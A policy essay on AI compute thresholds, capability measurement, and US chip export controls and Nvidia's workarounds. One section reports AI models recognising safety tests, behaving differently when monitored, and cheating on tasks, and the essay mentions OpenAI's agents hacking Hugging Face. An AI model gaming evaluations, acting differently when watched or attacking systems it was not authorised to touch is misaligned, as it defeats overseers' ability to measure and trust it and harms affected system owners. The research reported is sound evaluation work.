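The compute threshold may already have kept one serious incident outside California's SB 53. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the event did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). But SB 53 also mainly addresses very large harms, so counting more compute might not have brought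 the hack under the law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The evidence points much more towards ordinary progress as the explanation for Kaplan's disclosure than towards Anthropic designing its models to stay below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that companies would design models this way. In March 2025, six months before California enacted SB 53, Anthropic told Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the 2024 prices used earlier, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The executive order had used the same threshold until January 2025, but it imposed mostly reporting duties, and saving tens of millions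 of dollars was reason enough to train efficiently.

McCandlish says Anthropic has also argued for a lower threshold, recommending 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish adds that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. A company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to recommend a threshold that covers more of its own models.

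The sixfold rate predicts roughly what Kaplan disclosed. Grok 4 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, counting both stages, so a year later a developer could have matched it with about 3.3 × 10^25. Anthropic could have used twice that amount, produced a clearly better model, and still stayed well below 10^26.

Exact figures would better test whether companies are avoiding the threshold. If they were, many models would have compute counts just below it, perhaps between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26, and few would be just above. Progress alone would spread the counts more evenly. Kaplan's "considerably less" suggests that Anthropic's models do not cluster below the threshold, but one company's summary cannot rule out clustering across the industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, but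 this would help only if they gave totals for individual models.

The motive behind research that reduces training compute hardly matters for a treaty that caps compute. backslashN notes that many proposed agreements depend on inspectors finding every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed to train such a model falls to a sixth of the previous year's level each year, an operation can shrink at the same rate and go unnoticed.

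### What a better clause could count

The table ranks the routes by approximate size. The estimates overlap and use different tests, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The range for distillation includes the examples given earlier, in which student models used 2.5 to 50 times less compute.

| Route | Approximate gain | What a counting clause could do |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | 6 times a year | Nothing |
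| Distillation | 2.5 to 50 times, usually with some loss of quality | Add the teacher's compute |
| Reasoning training | About 10 times on science and mathematics | Count the operations, but not the extra value of each |
| Longer reasoning in use | About 10 times before scores level off | Nothing, unless it converts inference into training compute |
| Synthetic data and reward models | 1.25 times for phi-4; unknown for reward models | Add the compute, if the developer kept the data private |

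A series of models that train one another does not appear in the table because nobody has measured its effect. The gains could be larger than those from anything except better algorithms, or they could stop after a round or two.

Distillation is the best target for redrafting. It involves a large amount of compute, the American laws now omit it, and the developer usually knows how much compute went into its own teacher model. Counting synthetic data and reward models would currently raise most totals by a quarter or less, but it is also worthwhile, mainly to prevent developers from moving work there later.

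Models can become more capable by reasoning longer when they are used, so thresholds need a rule that covers use. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the compute spent on reasoning into training compute, but the gpt-oss results suggest that the right conversion differs by task. Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and adding a second one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to reason at length. The second threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1, but so many models now reason at length that adding it would come close to lowering the threshold a hundredfold for everyone. Caparelli Piochi would avoid conversion by having developers declare the longest reasoning their service allows and test for dangerous abilities at that setting. This works for models that a company runs itself, but anyone who has downloaded a model can let it reason for longer than its developer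 declared.

Better algorithms are the largest source of capability that a compute count misses, and no definition of compute can account for them. Epoch AI notes that if they were the only problem, legislators could keep a count useful by adjusting the threshold from time to time. New training methods make that harder because they change how much capability each operation produces, and by different amounts for different models. A legislature that lowered its threshold sixfold every year would keep pace with the average model but would still miss the next model that, like o1, gains more than average from a new training method.

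## Whether software capabilities can be counted as ships were

Counting computation misses the gains from better algorithms, so governments might prefer to limit capability itself. To limit it the way the naval powers limited fleets, they would need a unit to count, a scale for measuring each unit, honest measurements, and a way for outsiders to check them. The naval negotiators had a clear unit and a workable scale, and they managed without outside checks. Drafters of limits on AI models face difficulties with all four requirements.

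### The unit

A warship is one object that takes years to build. Japan laid down *Ryujo* in 1929 and put it into service in 1933, and throughout that time naval attachés had a single hull to count. An AI model is a file of parameters, which its developer can copy, retrain, merge with another model or connect to new tools.

Suppose a company pre-trains one model, fine-tunes it into three products, updates each product every week and runs 200,000 copies at once. An inspector could count one pre-trained model, three products, 156 distinct sets of parameters over a year, or 200,000 running copies.

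Sets of parameters are the easiest of these to identify, because software can calculate a short fingerprint of each file and compare the fingerprints. But even the smallest update changes the fingerprint, and the file does not show which tools the model will have or how long it will reason. Product versions match how companies test and announce their models, though the company decides which changes get a new version number. The number of running copies indicates how much work a company's models can do, but 200,000 copies of a weak model may be harmless. The whole system, including tools and reasoning time, is closest to what could cause harm, but customers assemble many systems that the developer never sees.

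For a limit on dangerous abilities, the most practical unit to count is probably a set of model parameters, tested in the strongest system a customer could build around it. Erben and colleagues warn that the model a developer submits for testing may not match the one it deploys, so the inspector would also have to compare the two models' fingerprints after release. If the developer updates the model every week, somebody must decide which updates require a new test.

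Drafters also need a starting date for the unit. The 1936 treaty required details of a ship at least four months before work on the keel began. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the European Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, usually between a few days and two weeks before the run starts. At that point the developer knows fairly accurately how much computation it will use, but the regulator has little time to prepare. If a company trains its model continuously, there is no such moment. They suggest that the company could then be required to notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

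### The scale

Naval treaties could set national totals because tons can be added together. Two 5,000-ton carriers used up as much of a country's 1930 allowance as one 10,000-ton carrier. Capability scores do not add up this way, because two models that each score 140 on an index are not equivalent to one that scores 280. A treaty could limit each model's score, but it could not set a total amount of capability for each country to divide among its models.

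The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt at a general scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who took different tests. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, each model has a capability (C), and each benchmark has a difficulty (D) and a slope (α) that determines how quickly scores rise once models approach that difficulty. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), an S-shaped curve on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

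The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Score at capability 1 | Score at capability 3 | Score at capability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 1 | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Hard | 3 | 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

Going from capability 1 to 3 adds 22 percentage points on the easy benchmark, and going from 3 to 5 adds only 4. On the hard benchmark, each step adds 48 points. Epoch AI's software starts with only the scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Epoch AI can compare a model that has only an easy-benchmark score with one that has only a hard-benchmark score, because other models have scores on both.

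The index takes little effort to produce, since it reuses existing results, and it ranks models plausibly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, that developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks, and that scores depend on how testers run the model.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at 10 degrees as at 30, but a rise of one point on Epoch's index does not represent a fixed increase in capability, because the spacing between models depends on the S-shaped curve the statisticians chose. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists defined the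 scale that way.

Measures with natural units do not solve the problem. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Log-perplexity also has exact units, but Lewis likens it to human reaction time, which is only weakly related to intelligence.

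### What a threshold needs from a scale

A fixed threshold does not need equal intervals, because a regulator only has to know whether a model is above or below it. Lewis points out that people mostly use exam scores in the same way, to pass, fail or rank candidates, and accepts that rough orderings of models remain valid despite the criticism. When Lewis replaced Epoch's scores with ranks, the ranks correlated with the original scores at about 0.97.

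Rules about the size of a capability increase need more than a ranking of models. Amodei's waiting period would apply to "significantly greater" capabilities, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubled rate of progress. A rule based on a percentage improvement would be especially unstable, because the zero point of Epoch's index is arbitrary. Epoch AI originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. A 10% improvement on GPT-5 was 0.27 units on the old scale, or about five months of progress at the average rate that Ho and colleagues found. On the new scale it is 15 points, or more than a year of progress at the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight reasoning models gained.

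A regulator would also struggle to prove that progress had doubled. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling within two to three months. But Lewis doubts even the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models and researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning. The newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so steady progress could look like a sudden rise. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. If researchers cannot settle this after two years, a company could dispute a regulator's finding of a doubling for just as long.

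Orderings are also least reliable among models with similar scores, where a threshold depends on them most. Suppose model P scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in language, while model Q scores 60% and 78%. On a simple average, P leads by 70 to 69. If the agency adds a second language benchmark with the same results, Q leads by 72 to 67. If the rule covers models with average scores of 70 or more, this routine change to the tests would release P and bring in Q, although neither model had changed.

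The agency could prevent this by writing a fixed list of benchmarks into the rule, but models soon score too high for fixed benchmarks to tell them apart. The agency would do better to define the threshold by a reference model whose parameters it keeps. Whenever it introduced a new benchmark, it would run the reference model on it too, and the rule would cover any model that did better overall. The choice of tests could still affect which of two similar models ranked higher, but a change of scale would no longer move the threshold. This works only for abilities that some model already has, because a cap on abilities that no model has reached would have no reference model.

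### Tests that no longer set an upper limit

One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, testers need tasks that it fails, and these are becoming scarce. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR's best estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. An inspector could not have certified that the model was below a 24-hour cap. Anthropic's automated tests could also no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the company's next level of danger in AI research, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers.

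Epoch's S-shaped curve shows why high scores contain so little information. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% represents one unit of capability, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% represents 2.3. On a test of 1,000 questions, the second rise means getting one question wrong instead of ten. If ten questions have faulty answer keys, even a perfect model scores 99%, and nobody can tell from that score how far a model's ability exceeds the test.

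Harder tests are possible but take a lot of work. If METR added 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and paid two specialists to attempt each one, it would need 3,200 hours of expert work before testing any model. Unsolved research problems avoid the ceiling, but each is fully useful only once, because its solution may enter the training data of later models. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people can take months.

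This weakness affects caps more than triggers. If a trigger's tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, the agency can presume that the model is above it, and the developer has to do some extra safety work. Under a cap, the same presumption would forbid every new model.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model can change the result, whereas weighing a hull does not change its weight. A government that wanted to hide extra tonnage therefore had to misreport it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According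 to 凤凰网, the report also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

Developers' own system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, contain similar findings. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined early versions of the model but could not properly assess whether it pursued the goals its developer intended, partly because it recognised tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, reports that Meta's Muse Spark more often mentioned being tested than any model Apollo had examined before. Researchers who studied the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests without showing this in its written reasoning.

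Chinese models show this behaviour too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes Neo Research's study of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are among these models.

Test scores can therefore understate what a model can do. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that this has happened in some capability tests, but most published evidence is about how models behave, and it is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but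 telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially.

A small experiment on a newer model can be reconciled with this. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in 7% once the instructions mentioned a benchmark and said it measured the behaviour of AI agents. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed the purpose of the test, which is what mattered in OpenAI's study too. The author calls the result very tentative.

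Scores can also be too high. AISI has caught models cheating in capability tests, and it treats the number it detected as a minimum. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to explain how they checked for such shortcuts and for refusals that hide what a model can do.

Apollo Research (2026) expects it to become harder to detect when models know they are being tested as they improve, so a legal threshold should not depend on formal tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Drafters could likewise let regulators count anything a model has demonstrably done, whether in a test, inside the company or for a customer. Under such a rule, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would have counted as evidence of hacking ability, whatever the models' test scores.

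### Checking how much computation a developer used

Outsiders already check some models' abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, but developers take part voluntarily. Compute ought to be easier to check, but Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the European and American rules have both relied on figures that developers report themselves.

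A developer might understate a training run or not declare it at all. To catch understatement, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware and model estimates with a third based on electricity use, and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. That margin is wide, since the American thresholds are only ten times the European one. The Commission already has the legal power to request the information, but a developer that falsified all of it consistently would pass this check.

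Cloud companies' billing records are more independent, but they give only an upper limit on the size of a run, because a customer may also use its rented chips for other work. They are less reliable when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so to get the records the EU would need help from other governments, or would need developers willing to request them as proof of compliance.

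To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They could also map large clusters of chips using public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute could justify an inquiry but would not prove a false declaration, because at the sixfold annual gain in efficiency, an honest developer could match a 15-month-old model with a tenth of the compute.

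Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute, rating each on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Cloud records are ready to use. Software that recognises AI training from its power and network use has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. The mechanisms treaties need most are among the least mature. They include chips that securely count their own operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

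Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Even the faster schedule takes five and a half years. If the sixfold annual gain continued throughout, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 5 × 10^21. That is below even the 10^22 operations at which monitoring would start under the MIRI team's proposed treaty.

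Meters do not have to be impossible to defeat. Ansari would accept hardware that reliably reveals tampering, the standard that international nuclear inspectors apply.

### Chips as the countable objects

Supporters of compute limits can answer that a treaty should count chips and data centres, which resemble ships much more closely than models do. They are physical objects, only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the United States already restricts their export. A treaty could also convert each type of chip into a standard unit and give every country a total, as the Washington treaty did with battleship tonnage.

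Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study, that inspectors can find the largest data centres from their electricity use and from satellite images. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and newer training methods let chips in many places work on one model while exchanging relatively little data. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing threshold this way. But the simulation goes far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half of MIRI's proposed cap and a twentieth of the European threshold.

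Rahman still thinks governments could detect such projects. Spreading a run over many sites wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips. A registry that records who owns each chip would make them harder to obtain. Rahman would combine the registry with rewards or protection for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, and considers monitoring internet traffic much less promising. The rule for registering clusters would cover memory as well as processing speed, because a rule based only on speed would encourage developers to choose slower chips with more memory.

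Even a perfect registry would limit a country's or company's total activity, not the ability of any one model. A cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips, roughly the size at which President Biden's executive order required owners to report, could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year if it ran at 40% of its rated speed. The owner could use them for one enormous training run, for a dozen runs of 10^26 operations each, or entirely for answering customers. The chip count would be the same in each case, and it would stay the same as better algorithms made the resulting models more capable.

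A limit on total activity may be enough for a treaty meant to slow AI development overall. If the aim is to prevent one particular ability, the chip limit would have to be so low that nobody could produce a model with that ability even by using every permitted chip for a single run. A limit that low would also stop much harmless work. An AI treaty could limit both the total number of chips and each model, as the Washington treaty did for battleships, but inspectors would find the limit on models much harder to enforce.

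## What US chip export limits show about redrafting a technical line

Chips are easier to count than models, but a rule about chips still has to define which ones it covers. The US government began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since changed its definition several times, usually after Nvidia or its customers found a way around it. Officials normally refuse licences for the restricted chips, so the limits have mostly worked as caps. This gave Nvidia and its customers strong reasons to look for gaps, as Japan did under the naval treaties.

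### October 2022: processing and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, had to separate chips suited to training large AI models from the many others in trade. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for China only if a chip exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so it scores 4,992.

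BIS anticipated several ways to avoid the limits. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertised. They also had to add together the scores of digital and analogue circuits, so a design could not stay under the limit by mixing the two. Computers containing a restricted chip also needed a licence. But the rule restricted a chip only if it met both conditions, so a designer could avoid the restriction by staying below either threshold.

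In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 followed in March 2023, with links cut from the H100's 900 to 400. Both kept the processing speed that matters most for training AI. Nvidia had a head start because the government had told it in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences.

Slower links between chips were a fairly minor handicap for Chinese developers. During training, each chip works on its own share of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others. Suppose an H100 calculates for 90 milliseconds and exchanges data for 10. On an H800 the exchange would take 22.5 milliseconds, so the whole step would take 12.5% longer. Engineers can hide some of that delay by calculating and exchanging at the same time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

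### October 2023: density added, links dropped

BIS concluded that chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable" training capability. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore removed the condition about links. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that condition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the condition, but the new definition omits it, as National Law Review also reported. The rule now covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800.

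Customers could still have bought a larger number of smaller chips, so BIS added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score (now called total processing performance, or TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 was restricted if its density reached 5.92. If an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,800 is split into two equal chips, each has a TPP of only 2,400, but the density is still 6, so both need a licence. If it is split into four, each has a TPP of 1,200, which is below the 1,600 minimum, so this rule would not restrict them, but the customer would have to connect four times as many chips.

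BIS also created a band for less powerful chips, which exporters could ship to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

Combining measurements narrows a gap only if exceeding any one limit triggers the rule. The 2022 rule covered only chips that met all its conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by weakening whichever feature its customers would miss least. Under the 2023 rule, a designer had to stay below the limits on both total processing and density. California's SB 53 has the same weakness as the 2022 rule because its full duties apply only to developers above both the compute and the revenue thresholds.

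Within about a month, reports described Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. Its TPP was 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just below the lower band's limits of 2,400 and 3.2, so Nvidia needed neither a licence nor an advance notice to sell it. The rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit at about 5,300, and in December 2023 the company announced a version called the RTX 4090 D with a TPP of about 4,700. Products clustered just below a threshold are a sign of deliberate avoidance. Anthropic's published statements about its models' compute do not show this pattern.

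### The H20 and memory speed

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was about 20% faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. BIS had not limited memory speed, and the 2022 rule had expressly excluded connections to memory from its measure of a chip's links.

Memory speed matters because a model normally has to read its parameters from memory for every token it writes. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and an H100 at most 48. A chip that is poor for pre-training can therefore be better at producing a long answer for a single user. That ability became more valuable after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, because long reasoning and reinforcement learning both require models to write a lot of text, so the gap in the rule grew even though Nvidia had not changed the chip.

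In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, but Nvidia could still sell the finished H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory speed, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia could not have avoided this requirement by slightly reducing the H20's processing power and renaming it. Officials had in effect used a product as the reference point, and an agency could do the same with a stored AI model.

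The government soon relaxed this restriction. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences for the H20, which it had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and in August President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS (2026) published a rule that ended the presumption of refusal for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, if exporters met certain conditions. This made memory speed a written limit, set well above the H20's speed. The rule listed Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, and the MI325X's TPP, at about 20,900, is just under the limit. Officials seem to have set the new limits to fit existing products.

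### From buying chips to renting them

A Chinese company could avoid all these parameters by renting chips abroad. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The chip stayed in a country where its owner could legally have it, and only the customer's data and results crossed the border.

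BIS knew about this by October 2023, when it cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended licensing requirements to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but only asked for comments on cloud services. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that renting was one of China's two main routes to Nvidia's computing power by November 2026. Nvidia had just imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners.

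BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, 37 months after BIS first described the problem. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS therefore recognised the gap long before there was enough political pressure to close it.

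The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed for a year, they could perform roughly 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold for AI models.

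Several clauses address foreseeable ways around the rule. BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips among several buildings. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies, its operator must then get a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get one. BIS also added a licence requirement for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

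Some gaps remain. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, but the same chips can also run language models, so BIS will have to find out what customers do with them. A company could also rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected operators and perform almost 10^26 operations in a year. If it joined the sites to train one model, officials might treat them as linked. It would not need to join them to answer users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of a model. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a consistent prediction by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them abroad.

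SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is about a million chips. Where buyers relied on smuggling, the remedy is better enforcement, since the wording of the rules already forbids it.

### The withdrawn control on model weights

A developer can also move a model's parameters, or weights, across a border instead of the chips. In January 2025 BIS tried to control this through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* reports that the rule covered the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, with separate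 terms for open models that someone had trained further.

Export law needs separate terms because the weights of an open model are already available abroad. Suppose an open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and an American company uses another 10^24 to adapt it for customer service. Counting everything would require a licence for the result, although foreigners can already download the open model, which accounts for more than 99% of the computation. If the count left out the original training, the company could add 9 × 10^25 operations, almost half the original amount, and stay below the threshold.

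It makes sense for a safety law to count the original training, because the finished model's abilities depend on all of it. An export law is aimed more at what a foreign recipient gains beyond what it could already download. A fine-tuning clause copied from one kind of law into the other could therefore count the wrong computation.

SIA (2025), the chip industry's trade association, complained that the government had written the rule without formally consulting companies and had calibrated it poorly. Nobody found out how well BIS's version worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had been due to start complying with most of it on 15 May. The rule of November 2026 formally removed the control on weights.

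The 2025 announcement also created confusion about whether an older chip licence requirement still applied. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences since 2023 wherever they were located, but some sellers may have assumed that this requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied in guidance dated 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement. An agency that withdraws a rule should state which earlier duties remain in force.

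### How long each repair took

| Rule or decision | What it limited | Response | Months to response | Repair | Months from rule to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both a processing score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | 1 and 5 | October 2023: links dropped, density added | 12 |
| October 2023 | Chips with a TPP of 4,800, or a lower TPP and high density | H20 | About 1 | April 2025: licence required, later relaxed | 18 |
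| October 2023 | Sales of chips, but not rentals | Renting abroad | Already under way | November 2026: remote-access rule | 37 |
| May 2025 | Nothing new; BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Possible purchases by subsidiaries | Unknown | May 2026: guidance | 12 |
| November 2026 | Supply of more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Too early to tell | | | |

Nvidia responded within about a month each time, while BIS took at least a year to repair a gap. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in speed. Nvidia had advance warning in 2022, and it may have had some in 2023 because BIS worked out the new parameters with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. Nvidia also made its Chinese versions by limiting existing designs, which is much faster than designing a new chip. Part of the government's delay was political, and better wording cannot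 make officials decide to close a gap.

Broad terms helped when they referred to something definite, such as a customer's ultimate parent company or the H20's memory speed. A vaguer clause in the 2022 rule covered any product elsewhere on the export control list that matched the restricted chips' performance. It worked badly. Exporters objected that they could not apply it reliably, and BIS replaced it in 2023 with nine named categories.

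### What carries over to AI models

The chip rules had advantages that rules on models would lack. A chip's main specifications stay much the same after it leaves the factory, and its maker has to publish them to attract buyers. BIS could find the A800's link speed in Nvidia's material. A developer can change a model's abilities with a few days of further training and need not publish the model's training compute or loss. Regulators of AI models would probably notice a workaround later than BIS did and have less time before the next one.

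In another respect, the chip case is too pessimistic a guide to triggers such as California's. Nvidia stood to lose sales outright in a very large market, so designing a special chip was clearly worthwhile. Developers usually have much less to gain from avoiding such a trigger, so the chip rules are a better guide to a treaty that caps models.

Chip rental is especially relevant to AI models, because people usually use a model over a network without receiving its weights. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they receive no code or other controlled technology. A control on exporting weights could therefore leave a foreign customer free to use the same model online. A rule meant to limit access to a dangerous ability would have to cover both transfer of the model and remote use.

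## Whether thresholds can be revised fast enough

BIS could rewrite its chip rules without a vote in Congress, but it still took at least a year to close each gap. Some legislators have given regulators similar power over AI thresholds, while others have kept that power for themselves. How quickly thresholds need to be revised depends on how fast the computation needed for a given ability falls.

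### The arithmetic of obsolescence

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6^t after t years. It falls tenfold when 6^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6, or about 1.29 years. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that covers every model with a particular dangerous ability would therefore have to drop to 10^25 FLOP in a little over 15 months to keep covering them.

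The naval powers revised their limits after eight years and then after six. The Washington treaty had called for a conference eight years after it took effect, to consider technical and scientific developments. Nobody knows whether the compute needed for an AI ability will keep falling sixfold a year for that long, but if it does, it will fall by a factor of about 47,000 in six years and 1.7 million in eight.

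Comparing building times with training times requires a shorter extrapolation. *Ryujo* took between three and four years from keel to service, so a navy could build two or three such ships in succession between the first two treaties. Erben and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes two to four months. A regulator would therefore have to revise its threshold about every eight months to limit developers to two or three successive runs between revisions.

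### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, a rule that legislators allow it to make on points they consider non-essential. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient.

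The European Commission's *Article 97* page describes the procedure. The Commission first consults experts from every member state. Once it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can block the act but not rewrite it. If both tell the Commission early that they have no objection, the act takes effect sooner. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

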